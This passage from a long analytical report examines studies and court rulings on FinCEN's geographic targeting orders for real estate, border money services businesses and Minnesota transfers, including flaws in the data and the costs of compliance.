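The disagreement over purchases probably comes from how each team identified company buyers. Zillow's data include a two-letter code for the type of buyer, such as "CO" for a company or "TR" for a trust. Hundtofte and Rantala relied on this code and left out purchases where it was blank.

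The blanks were not random. Collin and colleagues found that the code was missing for 46 percent of corporate buyers between 2015 and 2019, but for less than 1 percent of individuals. The blanks also became much more common from 2016 onwards, just as the orders began. This can produce a false fall in corporate purchases. Suppose companies buy 1,000 homes every month. If 5 percent of their codes are blank before the order, a researcher counts 950 purchases. If 60 percent are blank afterwards, the researcher counts 400 and reports a fall of 58 percent, although companies are still buying 1,000 homes a month.

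The real gap was large enough to have this kind of effect. The share of all buyers without a code rose to about 12 percent. Companies made about 14 percent of purchases and accounted for most of the missing codes, so the gap could have hidden more than half of all corporate purchases.

Collin and colleagues classified buyers by name instead, searching for words such as "LLC", "Inc" and "Trust". They found about 4.5 million corporate purchases, compared with 2.6 million under the code. The resulting series was much smoother, without the sharp fall in 2016. They also used the original coding to extend the original series to the end of 2019. Purchases in that series returned to their earlier level while the orders were still in force, as the pattern of missing codes would predict.

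Buyers probably did not leave the code blank to avoid a report. Zillow or its suppliers seem to have added the code when they compiled the data, and a blank would not have exempted anyone from the order. Many names without a code still ended in "LLC". Sellers' codes also went missing, more than 70 percent of them by 2020, although sellers had nothing to report. The problem affected counties across the country, which would explain why Hundtofte and Rantala found a fall even where there was no order.

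The name search also makes mistakes. Its list of corporate words includes "Homes", "Center" and "Foundation", so it will count some charities as companies, and it classified a mortgage trust as a corporation. But it can still measure a change between years because it makes the same mistakes every year, unlike the code, which begins to disappear in 2016.

Hundtofte and Rantala do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper mentioned that searching buyers' names for "LLC" gave similar results, which would be a good answer if the search included purchases with blank codes. Collin and colleagues took it to mean only that the existing codes were accurate. The original study also used property records from another supplier, CoreLogic, as a check, but those records were for 2015, before most of the codes went missing.

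The critique is convincing on purchases, but it does not explain why the studies differ on prices, because Zillow's price index does not depend on who bought a home. The difference on prices probably comes from the choice of comparison. Hundtofte and Rantala compared all the counties that FinCEN eventually targeted with the rest of the country from March 2016, and expensive coastal markets may have cooled that year for other reasons.

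A nationwide scare is also harder to rule out than an effect in the targeted counties. If buyers everywhere became cautious, difference-in-differences would miss it, as in the earlier example. The corrected national series shows no sudden drop. That is good evidence against a fall of two-thirds, but a fall of a few percent could go undetected.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

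The first order applied to only part of each market. In Miami-Dade, it covered about 7 percent of corporate cash sales and 38 percent of their total value. In Manhattan, it covered 38 percent of sales and 78 percent of value. Even if every covered buyer had left Miami-Dade, the number of corporate cash sales would have fallen by only about 7 percent, which is well within the uncertainty of the county-wide estimate.

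A more realistic case is that 30 percent of covered buyers stayed away.

| | Fall in number of corporate cash purchases | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade | 2% | 11% |
| Manhattan | 11% | 23% |

The width of the published intervals implies that the county-wide test had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in the number of purchases or a 22 percent fall in their value. It would almost certainly have detected the two-thirds fall that Hundtofte and Rantala reported, but it could easily have missed the loss of 30 percent of covered buyers in a place like Miami.

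The test limited to covered price ranges is more informative, because its interval rules out an average fall of more than about 8 percent in covered purchases. That limit is fairly tight, although the test weights a price range with a handful of sales the same as one with hundreds. If launderers made 20 percent of the covered purchases, most of them evidently kept buying, but if they made only 5 percent, all of them could have left without a detectable fall.

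The results for the first order are less clear than the averages. Over the following year, corporate cash purchases in Manhattan and Miami-Dade fell by an estimated 15 percent, with an interval of 8 to 22 percent. In the covered price ranges, they fell by 36 percent. Purchases by companies from the three secretive states fell by 43 percent, and those by new companies by 29 percent.

Collin and colleagues argue that other shocks to these two markets probably caused the declines. Mortgage purchases fell 35 percent county-wide, though the estimate is very imprecise. They also compared each county with a weighted mix of counties that never had an order, a method called synthetic control. High-value corporate cash purchases fell relative to the mix, but so did mortgage purchases, and the corporate cash share of total value did not change.

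This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. In the test of covered price ranges, mortgage purchases in the two counties did not fall, so a general slump doesn't explain the 36 percent drop there. The team's own graph shows that expensive corporate cash purchases declined in Miami-Dade after the announcement, but not in the comparison groups. With only two counties, the published intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The first order may have temporarily reduced these purchases in Miami, but the evidence is weak.

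The gap for wire transfers also affects this study. Thirteen of the 18 counties received their orders in 2016, so the 12 months over which the team measured the effect ended before the gap closed in September 2017. In those counties, the main test measured the effect of an order that buyers could avoid by paying by wire.

Only the five counties that joined in November 2018 had orders that covered wires from the start. Corporate cash purchases there rose by an estimated 5 percent, but the interval ran from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 40 percent. The confidential order of 2018 had reportedly covered these counties since May of that year. Using that date gives an estimated fall of 4 percent, which is no more precise. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an order without the wire gap would deter buyers.

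### Looking for buyers who changed their method

Even if the total number of purchases stayed the same, some buyers might have changed theirs to avoid a report. The simplest way was to pay slightly less than the threshold. In Miami-Dade in mid-2017, a company paying by check had to name its owner if it paid $1,000,001 but not if it paid $999,999. If many buyers avoided reports this way, there should have been unusually many sales just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

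Collin and colleagues sorted corporate cash purchases into price bands of $25,000 and compared the pattern before and after each order. They found no clear bunching at any of the five thresholds between $300,000 and $3 million. In the same data, they found obvious bunching in New York City just below $1 million, the price at which a 1 percent "mansion tax" begins. The test can therefore detect buyers who adjust a price to save about $10,000, but companies do not seem to have made similar adjustments to keep their owners' names from FinCEN.

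The lack of bunching contrasts with New York in 1996, when money transfers below $750 nearly doubled. A sender can easily split a transfer into smaller ones, but a home buyer who wants to get below a price threshold has to find a cheaper home or persuade the seller to accept part of the price off the books. The wire gap also gave early buyers a simpler way to avoid a report. The test would not detect a buyer who gave up a $3 million apartment for a much cheaper one, since the cheaper sale would fall far from the threshold.

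Buyers could also have used a trust, which the orders did not cover, or taken out a loan. A launderer who took a loan would probably want a lender unlikely to ask many questions, so the team looked at smaller banks with a record of regulatory penalties and at foreign banks.

| Possible substitute, number of purchases | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases by trusts | −18% | −36% to +6% |
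| Corporate purchases with loans from penalized banks | +5% | −19% to +37% |
| Corporate purchases with loans from foreign banks | −28% | −44% to −9% |

Displacement should have made these figures rise. Purchases by trusts fell, though not significantly, and purchases with loans from foreign banks fell significantly. The only sign of displacement is a significant rise in the total value of purchases with loans from penalized banks. The estimate implies that this value nearly tripled, which is hard to believe when the number of purchases rose by only 5 percent. The team's log-like scale greatly exaggerates a change from no such purchases in a month to one or two, which may account for much of the result.

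The team could check the use of title insurance in only six counties, five in California and one in Nevada. Buyers there did not use it less after the orders began. Neither study could test whether buyers had switched to wires, the most obvious form of displacement in the first 18 months, because the sales records do not show how a buyer without a loan paid.

### Too little dirty money, or too little to fear?

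Collin and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. There may have been too few launderers for their departure to show up in the totals, or many launderers may have seen no reason to leave. They favor the second explanation, which they call incomplete implementation.

Their evidence that there were many launderers is weak. They rely partly on the 37 percent overlap with suspicious activity reports, which they acknowledge is a limited sign of crime. The FBI's matches are better evidence, since nearly 7 percent of the reports named people or companies in its ongoing cases. These people and companies bought homes despite the orders. But if another 7 percent of covered buyers had been launderers and all had left, the test of covered price ranges could have missed it. The data do not rule out that there were few launderers.

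The late examinations and the absence of known seizures in GAO's audit are further evidence of weak enforcement. Title insurers did not have to check that the person named really owned the company, as Brookings notes, so a launderer could name someone else. Public ownership registers have the same problem. When Luxembourg's register opened in 2019, it listed a one-year-old as the owner of a major coal company.

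The team's estimate of missing reports is less persuasive. In the Zillow data they counted at least 26,415 corporate cash purchases above the thresholds up to August 2019, while insurers had filed only 23,659 reports. That suggests that insurers reported at most about 90 percent of covered purchases, and the true share could be lower because the Zillow count left out Texas. But the count seems to include all such purchases, however the buyer paid, so some of the difference may be early purchases by wire, which insurers did not have to report.

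Weak enforcement alone also doesn't explain the timing. In March 2016 buyers couldn't have known that FinCEN would take three years to examine an insurer. If they feared detection, purchases should have fallen at first and recovered as buyers learned that nothing happened. Miami may have followed that pattern, but purchases in the counties that joined in July 2016 did not clearly fall even at the start. A buyer who could pay by wire or name a false owner had little to fear, however active FinCEN was.

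Disclosure seems to have had more effect elsewhere. According to Brookings, deposits in tax havens fell by 11 to 22 percent after banks there had to identify account owners. New registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which launderers had often abused, fell by more than 70 percent once the partnerships had to disclose their owners.

The closest comparison is a British law announced in 2022, which required offshore companies that owned property there to name their owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, in *The End of Londongrad?*, found that purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to those by other foreign companies. They used a similar method in their US study, so the US result doesn't simply reflect a method that never finds an effect. Britain's register was open to journalists and creditors as well as the police, so owners had more people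 to fear. But the government announced the law after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when some foreign investors had other reasons to avoid London, so the fall may not be entirely due to disclosure.

A similar study of foreign buyers would be difficult in the United States. Almost all the companies in the Zillow data gave a US address, whoever owned them. In *The Mystery of Anonymous Investment in US Real Estate*, Collin, Mishra and Økland examined records from New York, Miami and Boston and concluded that current methods often cannot identify foreign owners.

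Neither study of the US orders appears to have been published in a journal, and no later work seems to have repeated the test with data from after 2019. The end of both the local orders and the national rule in early 2026 may allow another test. If the orders kept many buyers away, corporate cash purchases should rise more in the formerly covered counties than elsewhere. Buyers who expect the government to win its appeal may still hold back, which would make any rise smaller.

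### A lack of deterrence can still produce leads

FinCEN introduced the real-estate orders mainly to gather information, not to stop people from buying homes. The two studies measure only whether buyers changed their behavior, not how often a report helped an investigator find a suspect, trace money or connect a house to its real owner.

These two benefits can work against each other. A launderer deterred by an order does not appear in a report, while one who ignores it may give investigators a name and an address. If launderers would otherwise make 100 covered purchases a year, an order that deters 80 of them produces at most 20 useful reports, and one that deters none could produce 100. An agency that wants leads could therefore benefit if purchases do not fall.

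But the launderers would have to give true names, and whether they did depends on why the orders failed to deter them. If they kept buying because they did not know about the orders or did not expect anyone to read the reports, FinCEN now has a valuable record of what they own. If they kept buying because they could name a relative or an employee as the owner, the reports are much less useful and may mislead investigators. Purchases made by wire in the first 18 months would not appear in the reports.

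Sales data cannot show which of these happened, but FinCEN could find out by taking a random sample of reports and comparing the named owners with the owners that banks recorded for the same companies, or with their tax returns. It could also count how many investigations began with a report and how many would have found the same information without one. Brookings argues that the orders may be worth keeping for their intelligence alone, but that the Treasury needs to show how the reports have helped in prosecutions.

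## Choosing the amount and the area: the border and Minnesota orders of 2025 and 2026

The real-estate orders produced about 6,800 reports a year. Two orders that FinCEN issued in 2025 for money services businesses near the Mexican border reportedly produced 700,000 in less than a year. The first lowered the threshold for reporting cash from $10,000 to $200, which is less than a typical family sends home in one transfer. FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 after five months and has changed the area at every renewal. In 2026 it issued a very different order for banks and money transmitters in Minnesota.

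### Four versions of the border order

The border order was part of the Trump administration's campaign against Mexican drug cartels, six of which it designated as terrorist organizations in February 2025. FinCEN wrote in an internal memo that the order's purpose was "to generate new leads and identify new and related subjects in ongoing cases." The memo became public in a lawsuit by a San Diego check casher, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes it in detail. FinCEN gave much the same purpose for every later version but explained only some of the changes.

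| In force | Area | Cash reported | FinCEN's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April to 9 September 2025 | 30 ZIP codes in seven counties of California and Texas | Over $200, up to $10,000 | First version: leads on cartels, harder structuring |
| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | Five Texas counties, two Arizona counties, 11 California ZIP codes | $1,000 to $10,000 | Less burden on legitimate businesses |
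| 7 March to 2 September 2026 | The same, plus two more Arizona counties and three in New Mexico | $1,000 to $10,000 | More leads, closer scrutiny of money going to "areas of concern" |
| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | ZIP codes in the five Texas and three New Mexico counties | $1,000 to $10,000 | None for dropping Arizona and California |

In September 2025, FinCEN (2025) also gave businesses 30 days instead of 15 to file each report, and it enlarged the area covered. The first order had applied only to certain ZIP codes in the Texas counties, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents several of the businesses. The second applied to entire counties. FinCEN did not explain why it enlarged the area, but a higher threshold makes a larger area easier to justify because each business files far fewer reports.

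The March 2026 expansion added Phoenix, Tucson and Albuquerque. FinCEN described the general danger from cartels but did not say why it had chosen each county. It did not explain, for example, why it included San Juan County, which is in the northwest corner of New Mexico and borders Colorado, not Mexico. A law firm article, Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026), suggested that the new counties probably reflected changes in where cash was moving. That would be a good reason to expand, but FinCEN has not published evidence of such changes.

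FinCEN's announcement of its September 2026 border order does not mention that the order no longer covers Arizona and California. The most likely reason for the change is litigation. Courts had blocked an earlier version of the order in parts of both states, and The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) appeared the day before FinCEN announced the smaller area. The Ninth Circuit's territory includes Arizona and California but not Texas or New Mexico. FinCEN does not appear to have changed the border order since then.

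### One shop at six thresholds

Novedades y Servicios, the San Diego business that sued, cashes checks, sells money orders and sends money abroad, usually with one person at the counter. Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, told the court that it handled more than 2,000 transactions a month. She put the average at $300 to $450 and said at least 99 percent were above $200. The shop had never had a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a currency transaction report.

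For every 2,000 transactions, the shop files no reports at the ordinary threshold and about 1,980 at $200. The number of reports at thresholds in between depends on how many larger transactions the shop has, which Escobar did not say. The table assumes that 300 of the 2,000 are for $500 or more, 80 for $750 or more, 30 for $1,000 or more, and two for $3,000 or more. This distribution is consistent with her average.

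| Threshold | Reports a month | Hours at 8 minutes each | Hours at 24 minutes each | Hours at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| $1,000 | 30 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| $750 | 80 | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| $500 | 300 | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| $200 | 1,980 | 264 | 790 | 1,320 |

The 8-minute and 24-minute figures are both FinCEN's. Eight minutes is its average for all businesses, including large firms whose software fills in the form. For businesses without such software, it estimates 23.93 minutes. Escobar assumed 25 minutes, and the estimate on the form is 40 minutes.

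In this example, cutting the threshold from $10,000 to $1,000 adds 30 reports a month, and cutting it again to $200 adds another 1,950, because most of the shop's customers send between $200 and $1,000. On FinCEN's estimate for small businesses, the first cut adds 12 hours of work a month for the shop and the second adds another 778. The two cuts differ much less in their effect on a launderer. The first makes splitting about ten times as laborious, and the second makes it about five times as laborious again.

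The Treasury set its 1996 New York threshold above the typical family remittance, but in 2025 FinCEN set a threshold below the average. It relied on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that put the average remittance at about $390.

### What the reports cost

At 24 minutes each, 1,980 reports would take nearly five full-time employees. Escobar's own estimates differ. In her complaint, she predicted about 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours, a month, which is only about 1,250 reports at FinCEN's rate. In a later declaration, she estimated close to 1,000 hours. At 25 minutes each, that would be 2,400 reports, more than her count of "over 2,000" transactions clearly supports. Even 500 hours a month is over 16 hours a day, far more than one person could add to the work of serving customers.

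The government replied that she should have looked into software that files reports in batches. The manager of an El Paso business said such software could cost up to $3,700 a month. Spread over 1,980 reports, that is less than $2 each, much cheaper than paying someone to spend 24 minutes on every form, which supports the government's argument. But even with the software, a clerk still has to ask for the information on the five-page form, including the customer's address, occupation and Social Security number, and a customer sending $300 has to wait and answer.

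The maximum civil penalty for a willful violation of the 2026 order starts at $71,545, according to the National Law Review (2026), and each violation counts separately. An honest mistake should not count as willful, but the court noted that even a negligent violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,430, nearly five times the amount of a $300 transfer.

The only published total of reports filed is second-hand. *Mom-and-pop stores affected by Trump admin's anti-money laundering measure*, an article on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy based on reporting by The Guardian, says that 86 businesses had filed 700,000 reports by 23 February 2026. That is an average of about 8,100 each, although a few large firms may have filed most of them. In 1997, FinCEN expected only 300,000 reports a year from a nationwide $750 threshold. If most of the 86 businesses resembled Novedades, most of their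 reports would date from the five months when the threshold was $200.

By FinCEN's own estimates of the time each report takes, 700,000 reports would require 93,000 to 280,000 hours, or a year's work for 47 to 140 full-time employees. FinCEN did not make this calculation before issuing the first order. In its memo, it acknowledged a "higher burden" but called it "merely a reporting obligation", and it expected businesses to keep their fees about the same because the order was temporary and they had to compete with banks. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found no estimate of the cost in the agency's record.

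### The argument over $200

FinCEN set the threshold so low because, according to its memo, cartels divide their cash among many people, known as money mules, who each send a small amount so that the payments look like ordinary remittances. A mule who sends $390 at a time would trigger a report every time at a $200 threshold but never at $1,000. If ten people who gave the same address each sent $390 from different shops on the same day, no single clerk would see anything odd, but investigators with all ten reports could connect them.

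The ordinary rules are weak against this method. A money services business must report suspicious activity only when a transaction, or a pattern of them, adds up to at least $2,000, and one clerk may see only a single payment. The 2026 order partly addresses the problem by encouraging businesses to voluntarily report suspected splitting below $1,000.

The memo cited two corrupt businesses, in Sacramento and Atlanta, as evidence that cartels split payments in this way. Both had sent money to Mexico in small amounts, and both are hundreds of miles from the border. These cases show that the method exists, but a corrupt business could invent the customers on its reports or not file at all, so it is uncertain how much a lower threshold would have revealed.

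The memo did not say how large a typical criminal transfer was, or why $200 was better than $500 or $1,000. The CSIS study also gave FinCEN reasons to doubt that small transfers were the main problem. Moving $1 million in $390 remittances takes about 2,564 transfers, and the launderer has to recruit people to send and receive them. The study said that recent investigations pointed instead to Chinese money launderers, who can move millions without a dollar crossing into Mexico. It suggested lowering some thresholds to about $1,000, in line with Mexico's. The memo did not discuss that proposal.

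Investigators already had a database of small transfers at the Transaction Record Analysis Center, which holds more than 337 million transactions that authorities subpoenaed from money services businesses. FinCEN's memo cites a Department of Homeland Security article that recommends the database for finding corrupt agents, but the memo does not mention the database itself. FinCEN therefore had not explained what investigators would learn from the new reports that they could not already look up.

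Most of the reports must concern honest people. A Mexican research group, Signos Vitales, estimated that about 7.5 percent of the money sent to Mexico in 2022 could be linked to drug trafficking, according to Mexico News Daily's *Treasury targets 14 US counties where it believes cartels launder cash*. If the same share applied to the 700,000 reports, about 52,000 would involve drug money. The estimate is uncertain, and it measures money rather than people. The volume alone doesn't make the reports useless, because a computer can search them in seconds. But investigators need to have a name already or know what pattern to look for, and ruling out each innocent match takes time.

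FinCEN does not appear to have published how many leads, investigations or prosecutions came from the border reports. When it reissued the order in September 2025, its director, Andrea Gacki, said the reports would "continue to help law enforcement", but gave no example.

The order also exempts banks. A bank customer can deposit $9,000 in cash without a currency transaction report, while someone without an account who cashes a $1,000 paycheck at a shop is reported to the Treasury. Rob Johnson, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, points out that $1,000 is an ordinary amount to pay in rent. Money services businesses have to monitor their customers for suspicious activity, just as banks do. The exemption also makes the order less effective against launderers who can use a bank account. FinCEN cited banks as an alternative when it argued in its memo that fees would not rise.

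### Who left, and where they went

A week before the first order began, former officials quoted in *FinCEN's Latest GTO Will Rechannel Illicit Funds Through New ZIP Codes* predicted that launderers would switch to businesses outside the 30 ZIP codes. Switching would not have been hard in San Diego, where a competitor outside the area was a five-minute drive from Novedades.

Businesses covered by the order reported losing customers. It applied in San Diego for about a week before a court stopped it. Escobar said that during that week, 50 to 60 percent of the customers she told about the requirement left without completing a transaction. Some told her they would use a business in another ZIP code, and one said such a business had phoned to persuade him to switch. One Texas business reported losing 50 to 60 percent of its trade as customers went to nearby competitors. Another reported losing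 at least 15 percent, and a third said it was losing up to ten customers a day.

These figures cover only the first weeks and come from businesses that were suing the government or supporting the lawsuit. Nobody has published matching figures from the shops that gained the customers. Still, several businesses in two states described the same thing, and customers had an obvious reason to move. The evidence supports the prediction that ordinary customers would cross to the next ZIP code, but it doesn't show how many did.

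There is no comparable evidence about launderers. The owners could not know which of the customers who left were moving drug money, and a customer who fears deportation has as much reason to avoid the form as a money mule does. Braddock Stevenson, a former enforcement official at FinCEN, thought the order could affect undocumented workers as well as cartels, and noted reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would share migrants' addresses with immigration officers. Saira Hussain of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, suggested that the order seemed designed to squeeze undocumented people out of the financial system. The Treasury says its target is the cartels.

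Some customers may have stopped sending money. Evangelina Ornelas, who owns Nachita's, a grocery store in El Paso, said the people she saw leaving were unable to pay their bills or support their families. She was preparing to close the store's money services, which would leave her neighbors with fewer places to get those services.

The other likely forms of displacement are splitting payments below the new threshold, using banks and smuggling cash. FinCEN has not published data on any of them. After the New York order, customers shifted to smaller transfers. FinCEN could check whether the same happened at the border by asking businesses there how many transactions they handled just below $1,000, since the reports cover only transactions above that amount.

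Court rulings have made the area harder to study. In one Texas case, a judge at first protected only the ten businesses that had sued, so their customers could avoid a report without leaving the ZIP code. Businesses with an injunction remained exempt when FinCEN expanded the order in March 2026, according to Mondaq. So if reports from one neighborhood fall, less cash may be moving there, or customers may have gone to another area or to an exempt shop nearby.

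### Minnesota: collecting what banks already know

The Minnesota order targets fraud against public programs rather than drug money. The U.S. Treasury (2026) says fraudsters diverted state and federal funds meant for people who lacked food or housing or had disabilities. It puts the cost to the state at "potentially billions" of dollars and says part of the money went overseas. Since February 2026, banks and money transmitters in Hennepin and Ramsey Counties, which include Minneapolis and St. Paul, have had to report transfers abroad of $3,000 or more.

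The order draws largely on existing records, so each report takes much less new work than a border shop's first currency transaction report. But the order also requires the payee's address, phone number and email address, even if the customer did not supply them with the payment instruction.

On the border, a customer can avoid a report by using a shop in a nearby ZIP code that isn't covered. In Minnesota, the customer's address also matters. If a bank has a branch in either county, the order as worded covers transfers by customers who live in those counties, even if they arrange them at a branch elsewhere. A customer could still avoid a report by using a bank with no office in the two counties, or by sending less than $3,000.

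The bank or transmitter has to report whether any of the money came from a government contract or benefit program and, if so, whether the payments went to a business the customer owns in whole or in part. Suppose the owner of a daycare center receives $40,000 a month from the state and $10,000 from parents, all in one account, and sends $5,000 abroad. Nobody can tell whether the $5,000 came from the state or from parents. The answer would also be yes for many honest contractors. It is most useful when investigators already suspect the center of billing for children who don't exist.

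The business may accept the customer's answer unless it knows of facts that call the answer into question. A bank may see the state's payments arriving in the account and can challenge a false answer of no, but a money transmitter that takes cash over the counter usually can't.

Transmitters must also answer questions about hawala, a system in which brokers in different countries pay out money for each other and settle the debts later. They must say whether they use cash couriers to settle. When FinCEN announced the order, it also sent notices of investigation to four money services businesses in Minnesota, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN actions in Minnesota reflect shifting approach to enforcement* (2026). Such investigations let FinCEN examine a suspected business closely without requiring reports from every bank in two counties, but they won't reveal transfers through businesses FinCEN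 doesn't yet suspect.

FinCEN eased the order for banks on 27 February 2026, two weeks after it took effect. Banks no longer had to report transfers by 16 categories of customer with a low risk of benefit fraud, including government bodies, regulated financial institutions and publicly traded companies. FinCEN also temporarily exempted banks from supplying information beyond what the existing record-keeping rule required. It said this was to give them time, according to the National Law Review (2026).

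When FinCEN renewed the order in August, it kept the 16 categories but let the temporary exemption lapse. Banks therefore have to ask about public funds until at least 6 February 2027, when the renewed order expires. Davis Polk notes that businesses do not usually collect this information, so the order's burden on banks grew. There appear to be no published figures for the number of reports or the cost.

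The order does not mention nationality, but four days after announcing it, the Treasury issued a press release with "Decisive Action Against Somali Fraud in Minneapolis" in its title. The Minneapolis area has the largest Somali community in the United States, and many of its members support relatives abroad. Critics could object that the title shows the Treasury treating a whole community's transfers as suspect because of crimes by some of its members.

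The Treasury says the order will help investigators notice when stolen public money leaves the country and recover it for taxpayers. This is a legitimate purpose, and the $3,000 threshold should exclude most family remittances if they are similar in size to those sent to Mexico. But the Treasury has not said how much of the stolen money went abroad, how much of that left in transfers large enough to be reported, or whether people outside the two counties sent much of it. Those figures would show whether it had drawn the area around the fraud or around a community. Investigators also cannot use the order to trace stolen money that stays in the United States.

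Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has indicated that similar efforts may follow in other states. Newsroom America reported that on 30 October 2026 the Treasury announced further measures against fraud in Minnesota, and FinCEN issued an alert about cross-border payments through money services businesses and a notice about the misuse of charities.

### The national threshold that never fell

The plan to reduce the record-keeping threshold for international transfers from $3,000 to $250 would have affected far more transactions than any of these orders, because it covered the whole country, had no end date and included banks. But institutions would not have had to report each transfer to the Treasury. They would have kept the information themselves and, under the travel rule, passed it to the next institution handling the payment.

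In 2020 FinCEN argued that criminals were increasingly using smaller transactions, and it gave much the same reason for the $200 order five years later. Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency users, objected that the proposed change would expose more ordinary payments to "warrantless financial surveillance". FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew the proposal on 6 November 2026, before it had become a rule.

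The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies said more than five years had passed, the cryptocurrency industry had changed and further public input would help. They did not say that the lower amount had been a mistake, and they left open the possibility of a new proposal. FinCEN had withdrawn two other cryptocurrency proposals the month before, so this withdrawal was probably part of a wider retreat from rules for that industry.

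FinCEN announced the $200 border order on 11 March 2025, and businesses had to comply 34 days later. The national proposal to lower a threshold was still unfinished after six years. It went out for public comment, so banks and others could describe the costs before any change took effect. On the border, FinCEN heard from small businesses mainly through their lawsuits, and it raised the threshold only after they had started filing reports.

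The withdrawal also affects Minnesota, where the order is tied to the national record-keeping threshold. Cutting that threshold to $250 would have extended the order to transfers as small as $250. For now, the threshold in Minnesota remains $3,000.

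## Temporary order or general rule: what the courts have held

FinCEN issued the $200 border order without asking the public for comments. It said it did not need to, because Congress had let it act by "order" instead of by regulation. Businesses sued in San Diego, San Antonio and El Paso, and judges in all three cities temporarily stopped FinCEN from enforcing the order against the businesses that sued. The main question in each case was whether a command to every money services business in 30 ZIP codes is an order or a general rule.

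### Rules, orders and comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how US federal agencies make decisions, most of which are either rules or orders. A health department makes something like a rule when it requires every restaurant to install a grease trap, and issues something like an order when it closes one restaurant after finding rats in the kitchen. Before making a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them, a procedure called notice and comment. It does not have to do this before issuing an order.

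The restaurant example simplifies the legal definitions. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy, so it can apply to one place, or even one company. An order is a final decision in any matter other than rulemaking.

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, and explains why when it issues the rule. An aviation regulator might use this exception to ground a type of aircraft the day after a crash. The government does not seem to have relied on the exception for the border order, since it argued that the order was not a rule.

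Courts can also strike down a rule or an order as arbitrary and capricious. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, but they check whether the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

A lawsuit over these questions can outlast a 180-day order, so the businesses asked for preliminary injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a measure until the case ends. To get one, a business must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that this harm outweighs the harm to the government, and that an injunction is in the public interest. A judge who grants one has found only that the measure is likely to be unlawful.

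### Why the border order was probably a rule

The San Diego case produced the only appeals court decision so far. In *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), the Ninth Circuit voted two to one on 13 July to uphold the check casher's injunction. Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the majority, and her argument on FinCEN's authority has five steps.

1. Section 5326 lets FinCEN require reports only by "order". A different provision, section 5313, lets the Treasury require reports of cash transactions by "regulation", which means a rule.
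2. "Order" in section 5326 has the same meaning as in the Administrative Procedure Act. The government and the businesses agreed on this.
3. Three considerations separate a rule from an order: whether the measure applies to unnamed people or specific ones, whether the agency relied on general facts or decided disputed facts about a particular case, and whether it set policy or settled a dispute between particular parties.
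4. The border order applied to every money services business in an area of over a million people, relied on general facts about cartels, and set policy.
5. It was therefore probably a rule. Section 5326 did not authorize it, and FinCEN should have taken comments.

The government replied that the order was specific because it covered one type of business, in certain ZIP codes, for 180 days. Koh answered that rules can also be limited in area and duration, citing a restriction on importing elephant trophies from Zimbabwe. The government also pointed to its research on each ZIP code, but she held that the findings behind an order must concern the businesses it regulates, not just the places where they operate.

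Koh rejected the argument that any action under section 5326 is automatically an order if FinCEN finds reasonable grounds for it. On that view, FinCEN could require reports from any category of business anywhere in the country by labeling the requirement an order under section 5326, and section 5313 would have almost no purpose. She acknowledged that an order expires after 180 days but noted that FinCEN can keep renewing it. FinCEN has kept its real-estate orders going this way for ten years.

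The government may have lost the case because it agreed on the meaning of "order". It could have argued that the word has a special meaning in section 5326, which allows an order to bind a "group" of businesses "in a geographic area". According to a House report that the Texas court later quoted, Congress wanted the Treasury to be able to target a group of institutions in any place where drug trafficking or money laundering was "prevalent". That sounds more like a finding about a place than about each business in it. But a group can also consist of named firms, and in 1989 the Treasury expected to identify the institutions first and send each one its order by registered mail.

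Koh's third consideration also fits this statute awkwardly. Even an order to one named firm would usually just require it to file reports from then on, without settling any dispute. She seems to answer that an investigative demand is not a rule if it goes to specific companies for reasons specific to them. She cited a case in which the court held that an agency's demand for information from 38 companies, made during an investigation of Louisiana stockyard charges, was not a rule.

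The ruling on authority has larger consequences than the ruling on comments. If FinCEN had only skipped a procedure, it could take comments and issue the same measure again under section 5326. On Koh's reading, that section does not allow rules, so neither taking comments nor claiming good cause for skipping them would help. FinCEN would have to use section 5313, which suits a lower threshold for cash but not the later real-estate orders, because those covered wire transfers. Since *Flowers Title* rejected FinCEN's other basis for real-estate reports, the two decisions could leave FinCEN unable to require these reports from the whole industry, even in selected counties.

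### A memo dated "March XX"

The majority also found the order arbitrary and capricious because FinCEN had apparently not considered what it would cost businesses. The published order did not mention cost. The government relied on the internal memo that explained the $200 threshold, but the government's copy was dated "March XX" and contained visible edits, and the spaces for a senior lawyer's clearance and the director's approval were blank.

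The trial judge, Janis Sammartino of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, asked whether FinCEN could have written the memo afterwards to justify the order. The government's lawyer said, "I don't know what that xx means," and relied on the presumption that agencies keep proper records. Koh held that the memo's condition and the government's failure to explain it overcame that presumption, so the court could not use the memo to defend the order.

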